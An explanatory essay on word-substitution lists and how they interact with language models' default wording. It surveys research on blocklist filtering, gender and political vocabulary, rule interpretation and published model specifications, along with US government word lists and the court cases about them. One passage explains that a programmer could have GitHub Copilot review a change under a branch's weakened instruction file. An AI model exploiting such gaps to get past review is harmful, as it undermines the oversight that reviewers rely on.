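Developers can also apply a list before they train the model, by removing text that contains the listed words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the effects of this on C4, a collection of web pages that Google used to train models such as T5. C4's creators had removed every page containing any word on a published list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. Withholding one suggestion has little effect on a search engine, but applying the list to C4 removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

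Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of the removed pages they sampled were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Most of the removed pages the researchers read on this subject were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not.

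The filter also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. One reason is that the list includes words that are offensive from some speakers and friendly from others, such as a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop filtering web text with such lists.

The 42% figure is less certain than it looks, because a program trained on tweets identified the dialects. Deas and colleagues had people check C4 pages that the program had labelled as African American Language, and the checkers found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

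The overall finding still seems sound. Deas and colleagues counted again with the same program and found 447,032 such pages before the filter and 280,604 after it. That is a fall of 37%, compared with about 8% for the whole collection. They also used a separate program to look for grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and every feature they measured became rarer. They tested 16 other ways of filtering training data for quality, and most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans.

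## What the model decides where the list is silent or unclear

A word list covers a small share of what a model writes. Even in the invented passage about Priya, which was built around four entries, no entry applied to about 70 of the 82 words. The model's training determines what it writes where the list doesn't apply, and how it interprets ambiguous entries. An organisation that uses a list therefore adds the list's values to the habits the model already has.

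### "Correct" English and conservative English

In *Do language models practice what they preach?*, Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how readily nine models used gender-neutral English. They tested three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families, three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, and three of Meta's Llama models, the newest being Llama 3.1. All are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but few studies have tested so directly whether an instruction about good English has a political side.

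The researchers used 52 sets of role nouns, such as "congressperson", "congresswoman" and "congressman", and 40 sentences with a gap for a pronoun, such as "Hayden left ___ computer on". They combined these with 40 names, half of them gender-neutral. The GPT models faced only 12 of the role-noun sets, because OpenAI stopped letting outsiders see the probabilities that the test needed. The score for each sentence was the probability of the neutral form as a share of the total for all the forms in the set:

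```
score = p(congressperson) / [p(congressperson) + p(congresswoman) + p(congressman)]
```

If a model gave the three words probabilities of 2%, 1% and 7%, the score would be 2/10, or 20%.

Watson and colleagues then gave each model the same task with different opening instructions. Some instructions were to use "correct" or "natural" language. Others were to sound progressive, liberal or conservative, or described an attitude to language, such as wanting to be inclusive or to avoid "overly PC language". The researchers checked whether the scores under instructions such as "correct" were closer to the progressive or the conservative scores.

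For pronouns, they were closer to the conservative scores. This test excluded two Flan-T5 models because they didn't use "they" more when asked to sound progressive. For role nouns, the results were mixed when the instructions used political labels, but closer to the conservative scores in almost all cases when the instructions described attitudes. Watson and colleagues suggest that words like "congressperson" are better established than singular "they", so people of any politics may think them correct.

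The comparison with attitudes is partly unfair. "Assume you want to avoid misgendering anyone" comes close to telling the model to use the neutral form, so almost any ordinary instruction would look conservative beside it. Also, half the names were gendered, and most progressives would write "her" about someone called Mary. The pronoun result under political labels is better evidence because those instructions didn't mention language. It suggests that someone who put "use correct English" in a prompt for these models also discouraged "they", probably without meaning to.

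A second experiment varied how much the prompt drew attention to wording. The GPT and Llama models generally used neutral forms more when the prompt asked for the "best" word instead of the most likely one, or listed the words to choose between, even though neither change mentions inclusion. However, asking which word should "refer to" Hayden made "they" less likely, and the Flan-T5 models followed no clear pattern.

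A word list also draws attention to wording. If current models react in the same way, a team that installs Keith Oak's file may get more gender-neutral forms in places that no entry covers, and nobody could discover this by reading the file.

### What newer models write by default

*ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when nobody mentions wording. In April 2025, the researchers gave 640 short texts to GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and asked for a journalistic version and a funnier one. When a text called someone "he" or "she", the models misgendered that person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, they often added a gendered one that followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For neutral descriptions such as "healthcare worker", they chose "he" more often than "she". In a text about Eli Thompson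 cooking dinner for "the husband", GPT-4o changed the phrase to "her husband".

Whether some of these count as errors depends on the reader's values. Kotek and colleagues count it as misgendering when a model changes "they" to "she" for a "Mrs. Thompson", while many readers would think "Mrs." is enough to justify "she". But calling a doctor "he" when the text doesn't give the doctor's gender is a mistake whatever the reader's values, because the model has added a fact.

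Defaults also differ between models. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Claude 3 made moderate use of "they" in place of less familiar pronouns, and that Gemini 1.5 Flash did so more than any other model tested. So the same list entry about pronouns would change one model's writing more than another's.

In French, the wording of a question strongly affects whether models use masculine nouns for people in general. In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) gave six models general questions that weren't about particular people. Masculine nouns of this kind appeared in about 28% of answers when the question had none and about 79% when it used them. Part of this gap may come from the subject, since a question that mentions students or athletes is likely to get an answer about them. The models rarely used gender-fair forms without being asked.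 But Doyen and Todirascu cite research by Schmidt and Hess in which a system prompt requiring gender neutrality substantially increased neutral forms in German, so this default is fairly easy to change.

Models' political vocabulary seems to lean the opposite way from Watson's result. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) collected two-word phrases that one party's members of the US Congress use much more than the other's, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" and "tax increases" for Republicans. Models then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Every conversational model's text was closer to the Democrats' vocabulary. Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, leaned the same way but much less.

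The method has some support: when Rozado applied it to a million news articles, the results correlated strongly (0.80) with independent ratings of the outlets' bias. But phrase counts mix wording with subject. "Gun violence" and "southern border" name different subjects, so a model might lean towards Democrats in the subjects it discusses but not in the words it uses for them. Rozado also acknowledges that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English.

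These findings don't contradict Watson's, because the two studies counted different words in different tasks. A model's opinions can also look different when the test changes. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models which looked left-leaning on a Swiss policy questionnaire came closest to centrist parties when they voted on actual referendums. Someone writing a list therefore can't assume that a model generally leans left or right and add entries to balance it. They would have to test the particular words.

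The user's wording also affects the answer. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers moved towards the side whose terms the question used, with an average gap of 0.74 points on a five-point scale.

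Open-weight models, which anyone can download, switched sides in 16.9% of pairs when the terms changed. Closed models switched in 4.2%, but the rate varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched in 20.9% of pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in less than 1%. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept that the paired terms don't mean exactly the same thing, so some of the switches may be reasonable responses to a different question.

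A list that governs only the model's wording would not necessarily stop a user's wording from shifting the model's answer. A model might obey an instruction to write "people living in the country without legal permission" and still take a harder line with a user who wrote "illegal immigrants". The even-handed phrase would then make the shift harder to notice.

### Wikipedia's neutrality rule

A broad rule could cover cases that a list misses. Wikipedia, for example, requires its editors to write from a neutral point of view and explains at length what this means. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium could apply this rule. The researchers mixed passages from before and after editors had corrected them for bias, and asked each model to label every passage as biased or neutral.

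At best, the models correctly labelled 64% of the passages as biased or neutral, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the text of Wikipedia's policy to the prompt made no significant difference. The models also erred in opposite directions. Without examples to learn from, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, although only half were, while Mistral Medium called too many neutral. Both models had the same passages and instructions, so the difference must have come from the models.

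The models often treated strong words as a sign of bias. GPT-4 labelled one passage as biased even though its writer was only reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite". It failed to distinguish using a word from mentioning it, as a find-and-replace program does when it alters quotations.

GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of its removals matched theirs. It changed about 14 words per passage, compared with the editors' 4, and added more words than it removed. In one case, an editor deleted the word "unfortunately" and GPT-4 rewrote much of the passage. Telling the model to change only what was necessary helped somewhat, but it then missed more of the words that editors removed.

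The editors aren't a perfect standard either. One editor changed a claim that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to "treats", while a GPT-4 version used the more cautious "claims to treat". When 147 American crowdworkers compared rewrites without knowing who had written them, they chose GPT-4's as the more neutral about 70% of the time. They may have been responding partly to GPT-4's smoother grammar. They may also have understood neutrality differently from experienced editors, in which case the rule needs to specify whose understanding to use.

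These models date from early 2024 or before, and leading models have since become much better at following instructions, so the 64% figure is a poor guide to current ones. Studies from 2025 instead examine the rules that AI developers write for their own models, and find that models still disagree about what a rule requires.

### One rule, several readings

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution, or statement of principles, that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open models judged whether replies in real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising equality and protection against discrimination, at least one disagreed in more than 85% of them.

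Requiring all five models to agree is a strict test. If each independently approved 90% of replies, they would be unanimous only 59% of the time. But 85% is well beyond that, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with discrimination. A recipe for soup breaks a rule that every reply must "clearly recognize" a right to equality if the rule is read literally, but not if it is read according to its purpose.

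The five models tended towards broad readings, though this varied by rule. A word-substitution guide leaves room for the same choice.

| Rule in a guide | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "manpower" with "staff" | Change only this word | Also change "craftsmanship" and "man-made" |
| Use person-first wording, as in "person with a disability" | Apply it to disability in general | Also write "person with autism" |
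| Use neutral and professional language | Avoid insults and swearing | Also remove slang and regional idioms |

The broad reading of the person-first rule would go against the wishes of many of the people concerned. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites research in which 87% of autistic American adults preferred identity-first wording. An author thinking only of general terms might not expect the rule to apply to "autistic person".

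Authors can reduce this kind of disagreement. He and colleagues found that telling the models how to interpret a rule, for example by sticking to its text or following its purpose, usually helped. Rewording the rule helped too. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing this to "must not promote or condone" them cut a measure of disagreement from 0.265 to 0.027, where 0 means complete agreement. Most of the people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning, but the revised rule requires less, because a reply that never mentions torture now complies on any reading. An author who clarifies a vague entry may likewise end up with a different policy.

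Rules can also conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user asked for a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four developers gave substantially different answers to more than 70,000 of the requests.

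Five of the twelve were OpenAI models covered by the same published specification. All five broke it on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the document, since at least one of several very different answers should comply if compliance is possible. The requests may also have been harder, but the researchers read examples and found principles that contradicted each other. In other cases, very different answers all passed, so the specification gave no reason to prefer one. The three models that graded the answers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

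Word guides can contain similar conflicts. When someone asks for a term that a guide rejects, the model decides what to do, unless the guide puts the person's own wishes first, as Stanford's did.

A developer's own model may not meet the specification the developer publishes. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against documents from three developers, with 20 prompts for each statement. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's document 84% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's 74%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google's 64%. The researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. Google's figure is the least informative because the rules it was measured against date from 2022 and come from Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot.

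The wording of a statement affected how easy it was to check. Ahmed and colleagues found it straightforward to grade OpenAI's statement that refusals should typically be one sentence long and never preachy. A statement about preventing imminent harm was more ambiguous, and they thought the grading models sometimes gave failing grades to answers that followed its intent. Similarly, people can easily check whether a model has replaced "whitelist" with "allowlist", but they may disagree about whether its language is "neutral and professional".

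### Whether a list is less biased than the default

Defenders of word lists can argue that text written without a list isn't neutral either, because the model's default also reflects people's values. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that the usual aims of training an AI model to behave well contain assumptions that correlate with left-leaning principles. It also quotes Meta as saying that leading models "historically have leaned left" and that it wants to remove bias from its own. Developers therefore adjust the default deliberately, and users may not know what has changed, whereas a list at least shows which words its author chose to replace.

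This is a good reply to anyone who thinks deleting the list would remove the values, but it doesn't show that a particular list is less biased than what it replaces. That depends on the entry. For example, if a model tends to call doctors "he" when their gender is unknown, an entry requiring "they" or no pronoun makes its writing more accurate, and people can accept that whatever they think about gender.

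If Rozado is right about the models' vocabulary, an entry that replaces "illegal alien" with "undocumented immigrant" pushes their policy writing further in the direction it already leans. The reverse entry might bring word counts closer to balance, but it would also take a side. A model's default vocabulary may also change in the next version, so an entry that corrects a bias this year could exaggerate one later.

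Critics reply that a list adds its author's values to those the model learned in training. This is true of a whole document but mostly wrong for a single word, because the author's choice replaces the model's default wherever an entry applies and the model follows it. Training still determines the rest of the wording and how broadly the model applies each entry. A manual could use "allowlist" and "staff" throughout and still refer to every engineer as "he". A reader who noticed the approved terms might then assume that somebody had checked the rest.

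## Government word lists with opposite aims

Keith Oak, Stanford and the University of Washington wrote their lists with broadly similar aims, so those lists can't show whether the format itself favours one side. Since January 2025, US federal agencies have used word lists for nearly the opposite purpose, to remove the vocabulary of diversity and inclusion from websites, grant applications and research.

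### Removal orders, advice and automatic flags

In his first weeks back in office, President Trump signed executive orders to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes across the government and to recognise only two sexes. One order called for removing references to DEI principles "under whatever name they may appear". According to PEN America, a writers' group that campaigns for free expression, the White House said it had not created a list of banned words and had left agencies to interpret the orders.

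In March 2025, The New York Times published *‘Tribal,’ ‘climate,’ ‘discrimination,’ ‘hate speech’ among words disappearing in new Trump administration* (Yourish, Daniel and colleagues, 2025), a compilation of hundreds of words from memos and from official and unofficial guidance. A word qualified if at least one agency had listed it, and agencies used the words in different ways.

| Use of a listed word | What happens | Example |
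|---|---|---|
| Removal order | Staff or applicants must delete it | A preschool provider had to take "belonging" out of a grant application |
| Advice | Managers urge caution | A list headed "Words to limit or avoid in government documents" |
| Automatic flag | A search picks out documents that contain it | The National Science Foundation searched its grants for words such as "historically" |

The reporters also compared old and new versions of more than 5,000 federal web pages and found changes to listed words on over 250 of them. A National Park Service page about the Stonewall uprising, a landmark in gay rights, lost the words "transgender" and "queer". Yourish and colleagues acknowledge that every administration changes official language to suit its policies and has the right to.

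PEN America merged the Times's words with those in other news reports and counted more than 250. By the end of Trump's first 100 days, its count was over 350, according to PEN America's *A Five-Alarm Fire for Free Speech*. PEN America calls these figures counts of banned words, but they are counts of entries. The first version has separate entries for "bias", "biased" and "biases", and one entry is a category, topics that have received "widespread or critical media attention".

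Some entries also make little sense as style advice. The merged list contains both "prostitute" and "commercial sex worker", both "Hispanic" and "Latinx", and even "gender ideology", a phrase from one of Trump's own orders. Different agencies may have contributed the two terms in each pair. But a search tool would also need both terms to find text on a subject however it is described.

Most of the federal entries have no replacement, unlike those in a word-substitution guide. "Gulf of Mexico" is an exception, since the official name became "Gulf of America". A writer avoiding "whitelist" can write "allowlist", but a writer avoiding "disability", "disabilities" and "disabled", all on PEN America's list, can use neither person-first nor identity-first wording and may have to leave the subject out.

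### The Head Start lawsuit

This happened to some providers of Head Start, a federal programme that pays local agencies to educate and support young children from poor families. In late 2025, the government returned a Wisconsin agency's grant application and ordered its director to remove words including "race", "racism", "diverse" and "pregnant people". The director also received a list of 197 terms, among them "Black", "disability", "tribal", "mental health" and "women".

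It is unclear whether the longer list was a ban. CT Mirror (2026) describes its words as "discouraged", and the heading uses the phrase "limit or avoid". But according to PEN America, the director was told that it was a "complete list of words to make sure are not in your applications". The government covers at least 80% of Head Start agencies' approved costs, so few would treat such a message as optional.

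Federal rules require these agencies to report the race and ethnicity of local children and how many have disabilities, so the director couldn't see how to complete the application without using listed words. Changing "pregnant people" to "pregnant women" would not have helped, because "women" was on the longer list. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Government Bars Head Start From Using ‘Disability,’ ‘Women,’ ‘Black,’ and ‘Tribal’* (2026) points out that the law governing Head Start requires agencies to describe how they will meet the needs of pregnant women.

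Head Start associations had already sued over the administration's DEI ban and staff cuts, and they added the word lists as evidence. On 6 January 2026, Judge Ricardo Martinez ordered the government to stop enforcing the ban against Head Start agencies while the case continues. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is based on his finding that the government had probably acted arbitrarily, without giving a reasoned explanation or considering how agencies could still meet their legal duties. Martinez did not decide whether the lists violated free speech.

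The order did not immediately restore the old wording. A provider in Washington State told zero2eight that its approved application still left out training on trauma and autism (*Head Start Providers Happy But Cautious After Federal Judge Halts DEI Ban*). The provider feared that submitting a new version with the listed words would attract attention.

### Keyword searches of research grants

Other agencies used keywords to decide which research grants to cancel, and disclosed them in a lawsuit by researchers at the University of California. The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation took its terms directly from a 2024 report by Republican senator Ted Cruz. The terms included "ally", "institutional" and "traumatic". Stanford had also borrowed from older lists and, like the foundation,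 adopted someone else's judgement about which words to consider.

The trade publication Higher Ed Dive reports that four agencies told the court they had avoided assessing each grant individually. It also reports that the National Institutes of Health cancelled an $800,000 study of how discrimination affects the health of older gay men because its title contained "structural racism". A search like this doesn't distinguish projects that support an idea from projects that dispute it. A study arguing that researchers overuse "structural racism" as an explanation would also match.

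Even so, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in May in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) that three agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants over the views the grants seemed to express. The government replied that it need not keep funding research that no longer fits its priorities. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts* (2026), so the ruling stands while the lawsuit continues.

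In another case, officials asked ChatGPT which humanities grants related to DEI in any way, instead of using a fixed list, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The judge called the resulting cancellations "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination", as quoted in PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. Unlike a keyword search, a model can read a grant in context, but the officials' instruction already singled out one set of views.

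These rulings concern a government that withdraws money from other people because of what they say. They would not stop a software company from asking its staff to write "allowlist", and the government has much more freedom to choose the words on its own websites. The legal difference comes from the power that whoever wrote the list has over the writer, and it would remain even if the lists were identical.

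### The German asterisk

Public bodies can also disagree about a single spelling. In January 2019 the city of Hanover told its administration to use neutral nouns where possible, such as "Lehrende" (people who teach). Where German has no neutral noun, staff were to put an asterisk in the word, as in "Ingenieur*innen" for engineers of any gender. The state of Bavaria, however, has since April 2024 prohibited asterisks, colons and similar marks inside words in the official writing of its authorities, schools and universities. They may still name both sexes, as in "Ingenieurinnen und Ingenieure".

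A company that sold one writing assistant to both administrations could use "Lehrende" everywhere, since both rules allow it. But in the replication by Brohmer and colleagues, neutral nouns brought fewer women to mind than explicitly inclusive forms did, so this compromise works less well for anyone who wants readers to think of women. No single spelling of the word for engineers follows both rules. Hanover's asterisk is meant to include people who are neither men nor women, and naming both sexes leaves them out.

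The assistant therefore has to know which administration it is writing for. The company can put Hanover's rule in one customer's system prompt and Bavaria's in another's. The model also has to recognise exceptions, for example when a Bavarian official quotes a letter from Hanover and needs to keep the letter's asterisks. But if a member of the public asks for a job advertisement in German and mentions no rule, the model follows the developer's default, and either spelling will look political to somebody.

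### The US rule for AI models

The US government has tried to write a general rule for this problem. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to carry it out in Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

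The memorandum sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

In theory, this principle applies equally to lists from the left and the right. Trump's order is less even-handed because it uses DEI as its example of a dogma. The memorandum repeats the principle without the example.

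Suppose a vendor sells an agency a chatbot with a word list in its system prompt. The memorandum doesn't define "ideological". Replacing "whitelist" with "allowlist" might not count, but replacing "illegal alien" with "undocumented immigrant", or the reverse, probably would. The users didn't ask for either of those last two replacements, so the vendor would have to show that the list was readily accessible to them.

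The order supports the vendor on this point. It directs the Office of Management and Budget to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, among other documents. The exception is about what the end user can find, so it would probably cover a list that users could open from the chat window but not one that only the agency's purchasing staff had seen.

However, the memorandum doesn't require vendors to show their system prompts to users. At a minimum, it requires an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. An agency may request extra information, including system prompts, but the vendor gives this to the agency. An agency could also add its own word list. This might not break the ban on encoding judgements, which mentions only developers, but the model would still have to be "neutral" and "nonpartisan".

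Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy applied the rule in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff dated 8 May. The letter repeats the exception in its definitions, but the attached contract clause is stricter. Unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective, the model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The clause makes no exception for judgements that users can readily find. A vendor with a fully disclosed but one-sided word list could therefore comply with the memorandum and still break its contract.

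The clause also requires vendors to test their models for bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible. If the department asks, vendors must provide enough information to describe any system prompts that significantly affect the model's behaviour, though not necessarily the prompts themselves. The department can withhold payment if a vendor fails to correct a serious breach. For now, the letter exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

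Enforcement elsewhere looked weak in the spring. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate their own models and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Hickok also criticises the administration for expanding its use of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, after civil society groups complained that it was not neutral. Hickok's own organisation was among those groups, so this is one side's account. If it is right, how neutral the rule is in practice depends on which complaints officials choose to act on. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

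### Swapping the authors

The federal lists are an imperfect test of the format, because most of their entries have no replacement and many served as search terms. A fairer comparison uses two invented entries with the same form, one that changes "pregnant women" to "pregnant people" and one that does the reverse.

A find-and-replace program would apply both entries equally well, with results that any reader of the entries could predict. It would also make the same mistakes with both, such as altering the title of a book or the words of a statute. But supporters of the first entry want to include transgender men and non-binary people who are pregnant, while supporters of the second think health advice should say plainly that pregnancy happens to women. Whichever entry is applied, supporters of the other will feel overruled.

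| Property of a list | What happens when the authors change sides |
|---|---|
| A program can apply it exactly | Stays the same |
| It goes wrong in quotations and names | Stays the same |
| Outsiders can read it | Depends on whether the new authors publish it |
| It changes what a model writes | May change, because the model's default may already agree with one side |
| It favours certain judgements | Reverses |
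| Writers feel bound by it | Depends on the new authors' power over them |

The lists share only mechanical properties. Whether to publish a list is a separate choice. The University of Washington published its guide, while the public learned of many federal lists only from journalists and court papers. So the format favours neither the left nor the right, but it doesn't filter out its authors' politics.

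The swap also helps check arguments about lists. Stanford's defenders said that its list was only advice, and the heading on the Head Start list could support the same defence. Someone who accepts this defence from one side should accept it from the other, unless they can point to a relevant difference. The Head Start agencies stood to lose most of their funding, which is a relevant difference.

Despite their opposite aims, both lists share one value commitment, which is that someone other than the writer should decide which words are acceptable. People who think writers should decide for themselves will object to both lists, and they have more reason to object when a model applies either one to every user.

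## What a published list lets outsiders check

People who dislike having someone else choose their words can at least read a published list and argue about its choices. This is the main advantage of a word list over other ways of shaping how a model writes. A customer who knows that an assistant's instructions replace "manpower" with "staff" can predict that it will write "We need more staff". If it writes "We need more manpower", the customer can point to the entry it has broken. A customer who finds the entry silly can ask its author to delete it and leave the rest alone.

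### OpenAI's case for a public specification

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, written mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers, and only secondarily for the models. One benefit of publishing such rules, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that readers can tell whether some odd behaviour is "a bug or a feature". Someone whose assistant keeps changing "disabled person" to "person with a disability" can't tell from the output whether anybody intended this.

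OpenAI judges the document by whether it is legible, actionable and revisable. It is legible if people inside and outside the company can form accurate expectations and can find the relevant text when a model surprises them. It is actionable if staff can use it to design tests, investigate incidents and make consistent decisions about products. It is revisable if it changes as OpenAI learns, but not so often that nobody can rely on it.

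At least for individual words, most people can read an entry in a word list and test it without training, and an author can change one line without rewriting the others. But old copies of a revised guide may stay in use.

OpenAI also wants the Model Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", a standard that many word lists would fail. For example, OpenAI acknowledges in its rule against lying that the rule could conflict with the one about being warm, and resolves the conflict by allowing politeness but not white lies. In *Inclusive Language and Bias Awareness*, Keith Oak asks for terms that are "inclusive and respectful of all people". People on both sides of the argument about "disabled person" could agree to that and still disagree about which term is respectful.

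OpenAI also does not argue that its document is neutral. It accepts that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" is "inherently value-laden", and that a more intelligent model could not settle this, because intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make. It argues instead that people can see the values and dispute them. This meets the more lenient standard for a list, which allows value commitments if the authors declare them, but not the strict standard.

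OpenAI is defending its own document, the Model Spec, though it is fairly open about the limits. The Model Spec describes behaviour that the company expects to achieve within about three months, so models may not follow it yet. Training can also teach a model something unintended, and it never covers every situation. The Model Spec describes only the model, while a finished product may also include users' saved preferences, monitoring and other features. Readers of the Model Spec can't see these additions, or any word list an operator uses.

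### Five things that may be public

A company that calls its word list public may have published only the text. Outsiders might also want to know whether a particular product uses the list, which version it uses, why each entry is there, and what the model does in practice. Each piece of information lets them make a different criticism.

| What the public can see | Criticism this makes possible | Example |
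|---|---|---|
| The text of the list | An entry is biased or changes the meaning | "Suspect or criminal" is a bad replacement for "thug" because a suspect may be innocent |
| Which products use it | The list is unsuitable for this product | A list written for software manuals shouldn't govern letters to patients |
| The version in force | The product follows an outdated entry, or someone changed an entry without notice | The assistant still uses a term that the guide dropped last year |
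| The reason for each entry | The reason is false, or applies equally to words that the list allows | The objection to "black box" doesn't fit the term's own definition |
| Measurements of the output | The model ignores the list or applies it too broadly | The assistant changes "master's degree" |

Outsiders can't determine a list's effect from its text alone. Anyone can read Oak's file, for example, but nobody knows how many projects use it, so a critic of its entry on "manpower" can't say whose writing the entry has affected.

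It can be hard to establish which version of the list is in force. Programmers usually make changes in a branch, a parallel copy of the project, and ask for a review before adding them to the main copy. According to GitHub, when Copilot does the review, it reads the instructions in the branch, not those in the main copy. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to test new instructions, but a programmer could also use it to delete the entry on "master", add a database called "master" in the same proposal, and get a review under the shortened list.

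Companies can also stop publishing. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that a claim to have published the full specification is "basically useless" without a commitment to keep doing so, because the company could later adopt a secret version without breaking any promise. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) partly addresses this. It commits the company to transparency about important rules and the reasons for them, and to further transparency when it significantly changes a model's behaviour, for example through system messages. The commitment covers OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but not a word list that another company adds to a product built on an OpenAI model.

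Published reasons let readers test a list for consistency. If the stated reason for replacing "whitelist" is that the word treats white as good, a reader can ask why the same list keeps "white paper", and the author can answer that "white paper" doesn't praise anything. The heading "Ableist language" alone doesn't give a reader or a model enough information to predict which other phrases the author would reject.

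Measurements show whether a published specification affects what a model writes. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow their published specifications and explain how they ensure this. OpenAI has started to report how closely its models do so. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, and the company has published a chart showing improvement across successive models. OpenAI believes the improvement is real, but says older models look slightly worse than they should because the tests judge them by newer rules.

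Outsiders can also take measurements. Ahmed and colleagues built a program that turns a developer's published statements into test prompts and has other models grade the answers. They could check compliance only because the statements were public. Even when a list is public, counting can reveal effects that reading the list does not, as it did with the blocklist that removed so much African American English from C4.

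A word list is easier to test because a program can search for the words. One text containing "manpower", outside a quotation or a name, is enough to show a breach. Showing that breaches are rare takes more work. Suppose a tester collects 300 texts in which "manpower" would have been a natural choice and finds it in none of them. If the model used the word in 1% of such texts, the chance of finding none would be about 5% (0.99^300), so the true rate is probably below 1%.

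### An open file, a private prompt and a trained preference

A model might write "primary database" because of an instruction file in a public project, a vendor's private system prompt, or a preference it learned in training. The output could be the same in all three cases, but outsiders would know very different amounts about where it came from.

| | Open instruction file | Vendor's private system prompt | Preference learned in training |
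|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Anyone can read it | Only the vendor can, unless it publishes or shares the prompt | There may be no written rule |
| Use in a product | Visible in the project's files | Unknown unless the vendor discloses it | Unknown unless the developer discloses it |
| Version in force | The project keeps a dated history | The vendor can change it without notice | May change with each new model |
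| Reasons | Public if the author wrote them down | Usually private | Often unrecorded |
| Measurements | Anyone with the file and Copilot can test it | Customers can test the product | Anyone with access to the model can test it |

The open file is clearly the best option, but the people it affects may still not know about it. GitHub says that Copilot on its website doesn't display the added instructions with its answers, so programmers have to look for the file. People who use the finished software have even less reason to suspect that a list affected the wording on their screens.

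If a vendor keeps its prompt private, customers can sometimes still work out what it added. A customer who knows which model the product uses and can buy direct access to it can send the same requests to both and compare the wording. A consistent difference probably comes from the vendor's instructions or from other parts of the product. This takes effort and reveals only the entries that the test happens to trigger. The US rule on AI purchases gives vendors some incentive to show users their lists, because it exempts judgements that users can readily find.

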